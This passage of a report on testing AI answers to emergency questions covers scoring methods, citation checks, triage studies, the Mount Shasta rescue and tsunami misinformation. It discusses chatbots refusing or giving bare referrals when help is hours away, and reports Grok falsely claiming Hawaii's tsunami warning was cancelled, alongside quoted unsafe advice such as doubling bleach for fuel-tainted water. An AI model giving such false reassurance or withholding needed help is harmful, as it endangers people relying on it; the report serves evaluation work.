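| 9 | Double the dose if the water smells of fuel | Contradicted | CDC: bleach can't make such water safe |
| 10 | Stir | Supported | All three |
| 11 | Wait 30 minutes | Supported | All three |
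| 12 | Vitamin C powder improves the taste | Not addressed | No source covers it |

Claim 5 matches the EPA's *Emergency Disinfection of Drinking Water* (2015), whose table had a single dose column, with 6 drops per gallon. The agency now gives that dose for 8.25% bleach. With 6% bleach, 6 drops would supply about a quarter less chlorine than the EPA now advises. A model could easily pick up the old figure from a government website, since the Municipality of Anchorage still had the older instructions online in late 2025.

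Claim 6 is the dose that the Washington State Department of Health gives for bleach between 5.25% and 8.25%. It is about twice the federal dose, and nothing suggests that it applies in Texas. The answer presents the doses in claims 5 and 6 as equivalent, but one is well over double the other.

A claim marked "not addressed" can still be harmful, as claim 12 shows. The claim is probably true, because vitamin C neutralizes chlorine, and the answer mentions it after the 30-minute wait. But a user who adds the powder too early will stop the disinfection. An expert should decide whether to allow the claim.

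### Two scores and a separate rule

Precision measures how much of what the answer contains is right:

precision = claims supported ÷ all claims made = 8 ÷ 12 = 67%

Coverage measures how much of what the user needs is there:

coverage = required keypoints present ÷ all required keypoints = 5 ÷ 8 = 63%

The missing keypoints are the label, the correct dose and the warning about fuel. Both scores are mediocre, and a tester would probably reject the answer because of either one.

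Suppose the developer corrects everything except the remark about fuel. The new version tells the user to follow the label or, if they can't, to add 8 drops of 5% to 9% bleach per gallon of water, and it omits the teaspoon dose and the vitamin C. Ten of its eleven claims are supported and seven of the eight keypoints are present, but it still tells a family whose water smells of gasoline to double the bleach and drink the water.

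| Answer | Precision | Coverage | Tells people to drink water that smells of fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/12 = 67% | 5/8 = 63% | Yes |
| Corrected, except on fuel | 10/11 = 91% | 7/8 = 88% | Yes |
| The same, plus nine true remarks about storing bleach | 19/20 = 95% | 7/8 = 88% | Yes |
| "Boil it for one minute, but don't drink it if it smells of fuel." | 3/3 = 100% | 2/8 = 25% | No |

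The third row shows how padding inflates precision. The short answer in the last row is safe but doesn't help someone without a stove, and only the coverage score shows that. Combining precision and coverage doesn't solve the problem either. Their harmonic mean, a common way to combine them, is 89% for the corrected answer and 40% for the short one.

Omissions can be just as misleading. An answer that lacks only the filtering step and one that lacks only the fuel warning both have 100% precision and 88% coverage if everything else in them is right. Omitting the fuel warning is more dangerous, because someone could drink water contaminated with gasoline after a flood, while omitting the filtering step may leave them with cloudier water.

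A tester could give the important keypoints more weight. If the fuel warning counts five times as much as any other keypoint, the corrected answer's coverage falls from 88% to 58%, which looks about right. But if the reference answer had twenty keypoints, an answer that left out only the fuel warning would still score 79% with the same weight. Whatever the weights, enough correct minor points can outweigh a serious mistake in an average.

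A separate rule works better. An answer passes only if precision and coverage both reach a set minimum and it contains no critical error, such as telling someone to drink contaminated water. Under this rule, one disputed claim can fail an otherwise excellent answer, which is a reason to keep the list of critical errors short and to write it in advance.

### Where scoring by single facts came from

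FActScore made this kind of scoring popular in 2023. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people, and paid freelancers to split the answers into single facts and check them against Wikipedia. The score was the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, which is the precision formula above. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those versions are now obsolete, but the method is still used.

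Min and colleagues' score depends on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't conflict with itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well, but emergency guidance fits them badly, because stirring the water matters less than keeping fuel out of it and federal agencies disagree about which bleach to use. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that their score ignores missing facts. They give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explained how she got back into the line of succession.

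Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the researchers also built an automatic version. With the best settings, its average score for each system was within 2 percentage points of the human score. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, however, and the checker with the least biased averages was not the best at judging individual facts. Catching critical errors depends on those individual judgments.

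Most later work has tried to make the method more efficient or apply it more widely. *ElementCheck* (2026) summarizes several of these successors. SAFE checks each fact with web searches instead of Wikipedia alone. VeriScore checks only verifiable statements, and VeriFastScore uses a small trained model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact skips the search when the checking model's confidence about a claim is already high. *EAVer* (2026) uses a single AI agent for the whole process, and the agent searches only when its confidence is less than high for at least one claim in a group of related claims.

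A checker of safety advice should look up every instruction in the agency guidance, even though skipping searches saves money. A model trained on many official pages that give the 6-drop dose might be so confident in it that it never opens the page with the current dose.

Vladika and colleagues tested this approach on medical guidelines. Their checker split answers into a median of seven claims, compared each with the guidelines and rewrote those it judged false. Across four sets of questions, it caught 46% to 78% of the false claims and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct ones. On real cases from a hospital's tumor board, the rewriting improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. A flag from such a checker is worth investigating, but the absence of flags is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because the checker missed about half of the errors on three of the four sets.

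### Citing a page, a real page and the right page

Many tools now attach links to their answers, which should make the second step of the procedure easier, but the presence of a link is very little evidence that a claim is right. In Min and colleagues' sample, PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Some of the web pages that AI systems cite don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems cited. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses were also missing from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. Health was among the worst subjects in a second set of questions. When the researchers gave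 three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1%, so developers can largely fix this part of the problem.

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes an AI-written report that said the British competition authority closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024. The report cited the government's real page about the case, which lists the closing date as November 3. The paper also describes a correct figure for a corporate takeover with a link to a page that had never existed. A bad citation therefore doesn't prove that a claim is false, but it leaves the reader unable to check the claim.

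Mismatches of this kind are common. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, found that between 50% and 90% of medical answers from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. This measure is strict because a single unsupported statement fails the whole answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which covers newer models, found that of 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Its questions are unsolved research problems, for which full support is hard to find. Quoting a CDC page about bleach is much easier, so a tool should do better at it.

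Graders can mistake a page on the right subject for one that supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) had AI graders score relevance and factual support separately. The graders disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on topic but didn't support the facts in the claim.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) adds the question of whether the source is adequate for this user and what they intend to do. The 6-drop dose shows why this matters. An answer could cite the CDC's page for it, which is real and on topic but gives a different dose. The EPA's current page supports the dose only for 8.25% bleach. The Municipality of Anchorage's copy supports it word for word, so a checker that confirmed only that the page exists and matches the claim would approve an outdated instruction.

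### Knowing, citing and applying

A model can recognize the right advice but fail to name its source and fail to give the advice when someone needs it. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, measured these abilities separately with their benchmark, CPGBench. They extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 clinical guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international organizations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation between a patient and a doctor in which the doctor applies it.

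The researchers used each conversation in two tests. In the first, the tested model read the whole conversation, listed the recommendations it contained and named the guidelines they came from. In the second, the researchers cut the conversation off just before the doctor applied a recommendation, and the tested model wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the reply included that recommendation. The last column below covers 6,632 recommendations for which a delay or mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days.

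| Model | Recognized the content | Named the guideline | Followed it in conversation | Followed it, safety-critical only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% | 44.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% | 39.4% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% | 32.9% |
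| Huatuo-o1-7B | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% | 16.7% |

How often a model recognizes recommendations is a poor predictor of how often it follows them. Llama 3 8B recognized about as many recommendations as GPT-5 but followed only a third as many. All eight models recognized safety-critical recommendations more often than other recommendations but followed them slightly less often, by about 2 percentage points for GPT-5 and 5 for Llama.

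The bleach question has the same three parts. A model may well recognize "8 drops per gallon" as standard advice, and may or may not be able to name the CDC page it comes from. Applying the guidance is harder. If a user mentions in passing that the water came out of a flooded garage, the model has to point out, without being asked, that the water may contain fuel and that bleach won't make it safe. A test that asks "Can bleach make water containing gasoline safe?" measures knowledge of that rule, but not whether the model would raise it unprompted.

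The gap between recognizing a recommendation and following it is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The first test shows the model the recommendation, so it tests reading comprehension more than recall. The second allows only one reply, so a model that sensibly asked the patient a question first could score zero. Naming a guideline's title from memory is also harder than citing a page that a search has just returned.

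The guidelines are clinical, many of them for specialists, and the eight models date from April 2024 to August 2025. Newer models may do considerably better, and the percentages shouldn't be applied to questions about floods and fires. The three abilities still need to be tested separately for those questions.

One of the judge's rules would be unsuitable for emergency advice. When a guideline recommends against an action, Tan and colleagues count a reply as following the guideline if it doesn't recommend that action. Under that rule, an answer about bleach that never mentioned fuel would get full credit for the fuel warning.

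## Which errors do the most harm

Bleach does not make water contaminated with fuel safe to drink. An answer about disinfecting water might leave out that warning, or it might say to double the dose of bleach if the water contains fuel. A checker would label the first error an omission and the second a contradiction of the guidance, but either could lead someone to drink contaminated water. What the user is likely to do next is therefore a better basis than the label for deciding which errors are critical.

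| Error | Example of what it leads someone to do |
|---|---|
| Dangerous instruction | Run a generator in the garage, because the answer said an open door was enough |
| Missing life-saving step | Sit with a friend who has overdosed on opioids, with the antidote unused in a drawer |
| Right step, wrong order | Feel for a pulse before starting CPR on a child who isn't breathing |
| Advice for the wrong place | Dial 911 in a country that uses another number |
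| Too long or too hard to follow | Scroll past the causes of choking to find out what to do about it |
| Refusal or bare referral | Wait all night for rescuers without knowing how to keep an injured person warm |
| Urgency underestimated | Stay at home with an asthma attack that the inhaler hasn't eased |
| Urgency overestimated | Drive through floodwater to have a mild sore throat examined |

Whether an answer is an error can depend on who is asking. "Call 911 and wait" is good advice in most of Chicago, but it's a bare referral for someone high on a mountain. If the question is about an official warning, the last two errors become false reassurance and false alarm.

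### Multiplying chance by harm

The average harm that an error causes per answer has three factors:

expected harm = chance of the error × chance that the user acts on it × harm if they do

In this example with invented numbers, a tool answers a million questions about power cuts. One answer in 1,000 wrongly says a generator is safe in a garage with the door open, where carbon monoxide can still build up. Of the people who get that answer, 30% follow it, and one in 50 of those dies, losing 40 years of life (14,600 days). One answer in five recommends an unnecessary gadget. Half of the people who get that answer buy the gadget, wasting about two and a half hours (0.1 day) each.

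| | Generator in the garage | Unneeded gadget |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the error | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Chance that the user acts on it | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average harm to those who do | 292 days | 0.1 day |
| Expected harm per answer | 0.088 days | 0.010 days |
| Result of a million answers | 6 deaths | 100,000 wasted trips |

The generator error is rare, but it does almost nine times as much harm as the common gadget error. A tool that made only the generator error would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 80% for a tool that made only the gadget error. Because accuracy weights all wrong answers equally, a county that chose the more accurate tool would get the one whose errors kill six people.

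The two errors would do equal harm if the generator error appeared in about one answer in 8,760 and everything else stayed the same. Testers rarely know the chance of an error that precisely, and they know even less about how many users act on it. Converting a death into lost days is also a moral judgment, and some people will reject the idea that enough wasted time could outweigh a life. A rule that fails any answer with a critical error avoids the conversion, but someone still has to decide which errors are critical, and the three factors are a reasonable way to do that.

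### Missing steps and wrong steps

An early test of first-aid answers shows how much a chatbot could leave out. Birkun and Gautam (2024), in *Dataset of analysis of the new Bing chatbot's advice*, describe sending Microsoft's Bing chatbot the query "heart attack what to do" 20 times each from Banjul in the Gambia, Delhi and Washington, DC, in May 2023. They compared the answers with a checklist based on the Red Cross and Red Crescent's international first-aid guidelines. According to Ferreira Santos, Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, full agreement with the checklist was 7.3% in India, 8.6% in the Gambia and 16.8% in the United States. These figures are averages over the checklist's items and give no credit for partial coverage, so they don't mean that 83% of the American answers were false.

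The omissions were serious, though. Answers often failed to mention calling an ambulance, or starting CPR if the person became unresponsive and stopped breathing normally. Some gave the wrong emergency number, and some told the user to open the windows. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bing omitted key steps in 25% to 45% of cases, but in the original study that range is the share of answers with superfluous instructions that conflicted with the guidelines. The 2026 paper also covers a test in which Bing played an emergency dispatcher and failed to ask for the address in five of ten runs. The 2023 chatbot is long obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

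In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in First-Aid Scenario Recognition and Management*, West, Edwards and colleagues (2025) tested two later models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote five scenarios (drowning, an animal bite, an opioid overdose, a lightning strike and frostbite) and ran each three times per model. One researcher scored the 30 responses from 0 to 2 in six categories, using the 2020 American Red Cross guidelines. Claude averaged 2.0 for the accuracy of its first-aid advice, and GPT-4o averaged 1.5.

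GPT-4o's answers on the overdose failed to recommend naloxone, the medicine that reverses one. Its scores for that scenario were:

| Category | GPT-4o's score on the overdose (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 2 |
| First-aid advice | 1 |
| When to get professional help | 2 |
| Comprehensiveness | 1 |
| Safety | 2 |
| Consistency | 2 |

Advice that left out the antidote scored 10 points out of 12, or 83%, with full marks for safety. The safety score evidently reflected harmful instructions but not missing ones. The comparison between the two models is weaker evidence, because the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft the scenarios and had only one person score the answers. Both companies have since released several newer models.

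A low score can also mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Pediatric Emergencies*, Kular and Kumar (2025) put 13 questions about life support for infants and children to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on two devices each. Two trained raters, who didn't know which model had written which answer, compared the 52 answers with the American Heart Association's 2020 guidelines. Only three answers (5.77%) conformed fully, but the raters classed 31 of the others as merely superficial, in some cases because they omitted details that no parent needs, such as switching a hospital bed to its CPR mode. The raters also counted answers as hallucinations for allowing untrained bystanders to give compressions without breaths, which the association accepts when someone can't or won't give breaths.

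The ten inaccurate answers matter more. One gave a dose of adrenaline 100 times too high. Another included a pulse check before CPR, which untrained rescuers should skip under the guidelines. The adrenaline overdose is far more dangerous if given, but parents have almost no chance of acting on that error because they don't keep intravenous adrenaline at home. They can check for a pulse immediately, though, and delay CPR that the child urgently needs. The pulse check is therefore probably the worse error in a tool for the public, while the dose is clearly worse in a tool for hospitals.

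Results on other topics are mixed. Stevens, McCuskey and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Large Language Models on First Aid Treatment*, asked six chatbots about minor burns and found that all of them matched the American Burn Association's main advice. Only ChatGPT left out the advice to remove rings and clothing, which matters because a burned finger swells. Birkun (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation*, reviewed 19 studies of AI first-aid advice, including four that Birkun led. Eleven reported incomplete instructions, eleven inaccurate ones and seven superfluous ones. The errors therefore appear in many studies, but these counts don't measure how often a user would encounter one.

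### Correct answers that people can't follow

Birkun and Gautam also measured how hard the Bing answers were to read. They used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"Push hard and fast on the center of the chest" has 10 words and 11 syllables, for a reading grade of about 1. Nearly the same instruction, written as "Initiate compressions at the midpoint of the sternum, maintaining adequate depth and frequency," has 13 words and 26 syllables, for a grade of about 13. Gendler and colleagues reported that the Bing answers scored between 10th and 12th grade.

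Newer chatbots still give answers that are hard to read. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*, tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash, DeepSeek-V4 and Doubao on 25 common post-earthquake health questions. They asked in English and Chinese, with and without the "thinking" modes in which a model reasons at length before answering. Two disaster medicine experts scored the 600 responses without seeing which chatbot had produced them. ChatGPT and Gemini generally did best, but all four chatbots' English answers were above the recommended eighth-grade reading level.

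The thinking modes did not consistently improve the answers, and on several platforms they made them less actionable, meaning it was harder to tell what to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that completeness may come at the expense of actionability. Scoring answers only on coverage can therefore be misleading, since a tool can add keypoints until the important instruction is hard to find. The study used expert ratings and formulas rather than tests with people in an emergency, so it doesn't show how many readers would fail to follow the advice. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

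The readability formula doesn't measure the order of the sentences or the total length. Forty short sentences can have a first-grade score and still be useless to someone whose child is choking. A simple extra check is to count the words before the first action the user has to take.

### Too little urgency, or too much

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, studied whether OpenAI's consumer health tool recommends care soon enough. Doctors wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose one of four levels of urgency. In half the cases, only one level was right:

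| Correct level | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

Overall accuracy on these cases was 66%. The tool underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 emergency responses and overestimated it in 83 of the 128 responses for people who could have stayed at home. Correcting all 33 missed emergencies would raise overall accuracy by 7 percentage points, while correcting the 83 unnecessary appointments would raise it by 17. A developer trying to improve the average would therefore start with minor complaints such as sore throats, though none of those 83 responses sent anyone to an emergency department.

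News coverage centered on the 52% of emergencies missed, but that figure comes from only four cases. They covered two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate check on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool missed none in 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with patients who could still talk and drink but were likely to get worse.

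Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same 60 cases on six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the rate of underestimated urgency depended heavily on the form of the answer:

| Format | Urgency underestimated |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
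| Patient's own words, free-text answer | 50% |
| Patient's own words, one-letter answer | 21% |

The free-text answers recommended care the same day, often with a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a blood test result was high or if the patient couldn't do the test. The graders had to fit that advice into one of four levels, and they chose "within 24 to 48 hours." A patient who follows such an answer loses perhaps a few hours rather than two days.

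The reply doesn't show that the models are reliable, however. When the asthma case listed only symptoms, just 4 of 12 runs recommended the emergency department, even in the original format. The clinician who audited the answers doubted that this case was a clear emergency, so part of the dispute is between doctors. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the tools recognize textbook emergencies, but they don't establish how often the tools recognize less obvious ones.

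The largest of these tests found mostly the opposite error, recommending more urgent care than the case needed. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave 112 psychiatric cases to 15 chatbots, most of them released between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were of this kind. The chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). They also rated their confidence, and it was high for all 23, so the ratings would not have alerted a user to the mistake.

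There were about 33 overestimates for each underestimate, so the underestimates did more harm in total only if each was, on average, more than 33 times as bad. That seems plausible for a suicidal patient who waits two days. But a quarter of the test cases were emergencies, a much higher share than a public chatbot is likely to receive, so the ratio of overestimates to underestimates would probably be even higher in real use. Overestimating also does more harm in a disaster, when the emergency department may be full and the road to it flooded.

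Existing services make these errors too. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department, while the British health service's online symptom checker referred one, a sudden form of glaucoma that threatens sight, to a nurse by phone. Five cases are too few to rank the tools, but they illustrate that the harm from a chatbot's error depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot.

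### The Mount Shasta rescue

Three novice climbers set out to climb Mount Shasta, a 14,000-foot volcano in California, at 3 a.m. on August 30, 2026. Engadget's *PSA* reports that Google's Gemini had told them to prepare for an eight-hour trek, and that they carried no warm clothing and just enough food and water for a short climb. They took 16 hours to reach the summit.

FOX Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways* gives the Forest Service's account of the climb. At 1 p.m. the three climbers were at 11,000 feet and debated turning back. Two hours later they met two other groups. One advised them to turn around, and the other encouraged them to go on. They reached the top at 7 p.m., and on the way down the phone they were using for navigation died. They called 911 at about 8 p.m. One climber fell and injured a knee, and all three spent the night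 in a canyon. Rangers reached them at 9:30 the next morning.

The Siskiyou County Sheriff's Office called the climbers' reliance on Gemini "a critical misstep," according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026). Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, was less sure. "It wasn't terrible information," he told the station, and he also blamed the climbers' own decisions. Rangers recommend turning back at noon. An eight-hour ascent from 3 a.m. would have ended at 11 a.m., so even with the bad estimate, the party would have got down in daylight if they had turned back at noon. The estimate better explains why they carried small daypacks than why they were on the summit at dusk.

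A rescue report can show what happened on the mountain and what the climbers remember asking, but not what they would have done without Gemini. They had also used YouTube and a hiking app, and plenty of climbers get into trouble on the same route without AI. Sweeney (2025), in *Climber injured in fall off cliff found after overnight search*, reported six calls for help there within two weeks in August 2025. The U.S. Forest Service considers it the mountain's easiest route, yet both people who died on Shasta in 2025 died there. A reviewer would need to read the conversation itself to find out whether Gemini gave a dangerous instruction or left out a vital one, and whether the climbers mentioned that they were beginners.

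Other people also tend to state the causal claim more firmly when they repeat it. OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says that inadequate advice from Gemini led to the climbers becoming stranded. Its summary, which the site marks as AI-generated, doesn't mention the video, the app or the group that urged them on.

Showing that AI makes climbing more dangerous would require comparing rescue rates among climbers who used it and climbers who didn't. Peterson provides some of the numbers. Meyers's office averages a dozen rescues a year, and 2026 was shaping up to be an average year. At Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. If the share on Shasta were the same and AI had no effect on safety, about three of a dozen rescues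 would involve people who had used it. Meyers knew of one, which is no evidence of a rise. That doesn't prove AI is harmless, because rescued climbers may not mention using it and Grand Teton attracts different visitors from Shasta.

### When a refusal does harm

The climbers waited more than 13 hours between their call and the rangers' arrival, and high winds then prevented a helicopter rescue. If one of them had still had a working phone and had asked a chatbot how to get through the night with an injured knee, "Contact emergency services" would have been accurate but useless, because they had already called.

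Whether a tool should answer depends on how likely it is to be wrong and on what the person loses if it says nothing. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, B the benefit of a right answer compared with no answer, and H the harm of a wrong one. Answering is better on average when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, which means when:

p < B ÷ (B + H)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the tool should answer whenever it is right more than half the time. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the tool should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. A right answer adds little for someone who can reach a poison center within a minute, so a referral is usually the better reply. It adds much more for someone on a mountain at midnight with no other source of good advice.

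Outright refusals may not be the main problem. In Birkun's review, three of the 19 studies reported that a tool failed to produce the content requested. A bare referral, such as "call 911" with no other advice, is harder to spot in test results because its one claim is correct and it scores 100% for precision. Chatbots can also give advice alongside a referral. All six in the burns test recommended seeing a healthcare provider in response to every question, and they also explained how to cool and cover the burn. A test will detect bare referrals only if some of its questions state that help is hours away and its reference answers require instructions for what to do until then.

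## Answers about warnings that are in force now

A reference answer about bleach stays valid until an agency revises its page. Nobody can write one in advance for "Is there a tsunami warning in Hawaii?", because the correct answer depends on the time and place. To check a tool's answer afterwards, a tester needs a record of the alerts that were in force for the user's location when the tool replied.

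The tool gives false reassurance when it tells a user, or implies, that there is no danger while an official alert is in force. It raises a false alarm when it tells a user there is danger but no alert or hazard exists.

### The tsunami of July 2025

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka coast sent a tsunami across the Pacific. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), part of the National Weather Service, sent messages to Hawaii's emergency managers. The times below come from those messages and from a later timeline in *PTWC Response as a US TWC* by McCreery, the center's director.

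| Hawaii time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | Earthquake |
| 1:33 pm | The center issues a tsunami watch for Hawaii |
| 2:43 pm | It issues a warning and expects the first wave at 7:17 pm |
| 3:51 pm | It confirms that the warning "continues in effect" |
| 7:10 pm | The tsunami begins to affect Hawaii |
| 10:38 pm | The center downgrades the warning to an advisory |
| 8:58 am, July 30 | It cancels the advisory |

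A tsunami warning usually urges people to move inland or to high ground, as KQED explains, while an advisory is about strong currents and dangerous waves near the water.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, repeatedly told users that the center had cancelled Hawaii's warning when it hadn't. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, a reprint of an SFGATE report, describes a reply that put the cancellation at 3:23 pm and added "Hawaii is safe." According to the reply, data had shown no significant waves and there had been no impacts. But the first wave was still almost four hours away at 3:23, so the lack of impacts wasn't evidence of safety. Contrary to the reply, a deep-ocean sensor had already recorded a wave of 0.9 meters, which McCreery said confirmed a major tsunami. Water at the Kahului gauge, on Maui, later reached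 1.74 meters above normal sea level.

Four minutes after the false reply, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. A tester who asked only once could have seen either answer.

Users reported similar errors in Google's AI summaries, for Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic had made the summary appear by adding "+ai" to the search, so an ordinary search may not have shown it. A Google spokesperson said that Search updates quickly from new web content and now showed a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami. X did not respond to SFGATE. Grok answered one complaint with the generated reply "We'll improve accuracy," which is not a commitment from the company.

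Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that*, also reports Grok's error. Neither article counts the wrong answers or identifies anyone who stayed on the coast because of one. The tsunami did no major damage. The case shows that a widely used chatbot can invent a cancellation, but not how often this happens.

That same evening, the correct answer depended on location. Guam was only under a watch and then an advisory, which the center cancelled about a minute after it downgraded Hawaii's warning. At 10:45 pm Hawaii time, "the tsunami alert is over" was therefore true in Guam but false in Honolulu.

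The answer also depended on which authority the user needed. Maui Now's *Tsunami updates for Wednesday* (2025) reports that Maui County lifted its evacuations at 11:05 pm, though the advisory lasted until morning. A Maui resident who asked at 11:30 could go home but not down to the harbor. The Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025) carries a correction, timed at 11:25, that evacuations were no longer required. A tool that had copied the first version could have been wrong ten minutes later.

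### Replaying real alerts

Screenshots can't give an error rate, but *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured one by replaying real alerts to a language model. The idea came from testing a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. A version without access to alerts said there were none, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

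The service's data feed mainly carries current alerts, so Fadurudeen had to save them as they appeared. A program polled 61 American cities and 6 foreign ones every ten minutes from October 19 to 23, 2026. Fadurudeen then froze 117 cases, each with the location, the weather, the alerts and the time:

- 69 cases with an official alert in force, mostly for coastal hazards, floods and air quality
- 32 quiet cases in American cities with no alert
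- 16 cases in foreign cities that the National Weather Service doesn't cover

Fadurudeen wrote the assistant, Stormwise, which is open-source software. It looks up the current weather and any active alerts for a location and passes them to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model receives each alert's name, severity, urgency, area and headline, but not the full text or the official instructions. It must fill in a form with the main concern, a severity from "none" to "extreme," the steps to take and its reasoning.

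Fadurudeen ran every case through five versions. The neutral prompt left out Stormwise's own instructions about what to do when there are no alerts.

| Version | False reassurance during alerts | Any alarm on quiet days | Alarm rated moderate or higher on quiet days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) |
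| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, told to disclose that it can't see them | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Bare question, no data or instructions | 0 of 69 | No rating | No rating |

The model responded to the bare question all 69 times by asking what the user was preparing for, so the zero in the last row is not a success.

Giving the model the alerts removed false reassurance, and the difference on the same 69 cases is far too large to be chance. The full system's true rate of false reassurance could still be about 5%. All 57 cases of false reassurance were implicit. The responses described calm conditions or no immediate threat without denying that an alert existed, unlike the flat denials seen in Tucson and from Grok. Users may find implicit false reassurance harder to catch because it makes no claim about alerts that they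 could look up.

A response can also avoid false reassurance without addressing the right hazard. Of the full system's 66 responses, 58 dealt with the alert correctly, three played it down and four discussed a different hazard. With the neutral prompt and no alerts, only 17 of 69 responses addressed the right hazard.

Fadurudeen labeled all 342 responses by hand, after an automated text search had missed most of the false reassurance. A first pass had flagged six of the full system's responses. Fadurudeen then wrote a more detailed scheme that excluded all six because each had named the alert. The distinction is reasonable, but Fadurudeen, who built the system, drew it after seeing the result, and nobody else has labeled the responses. The gap between the versions with and without alerts is large enough that some relabeling would not eliminate it, but the full system's count of exactly zero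 is less certain.

The study covers one assistant and one model over four days in late October. The frozen set has no alerts rated "extreme" and almost none for tornadoes, hurricanes, heat or fire weather. The computer that collected the alerts was asleep for 77% of the time, so short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods, are the most likely to be missing. Fadurudeen didn't score the quality of the advice, so a response could acknowledge a flood warning, tell the user to drive through the water and still not be labeled as false reassurance.

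### Quiet days and one sentence of instructions

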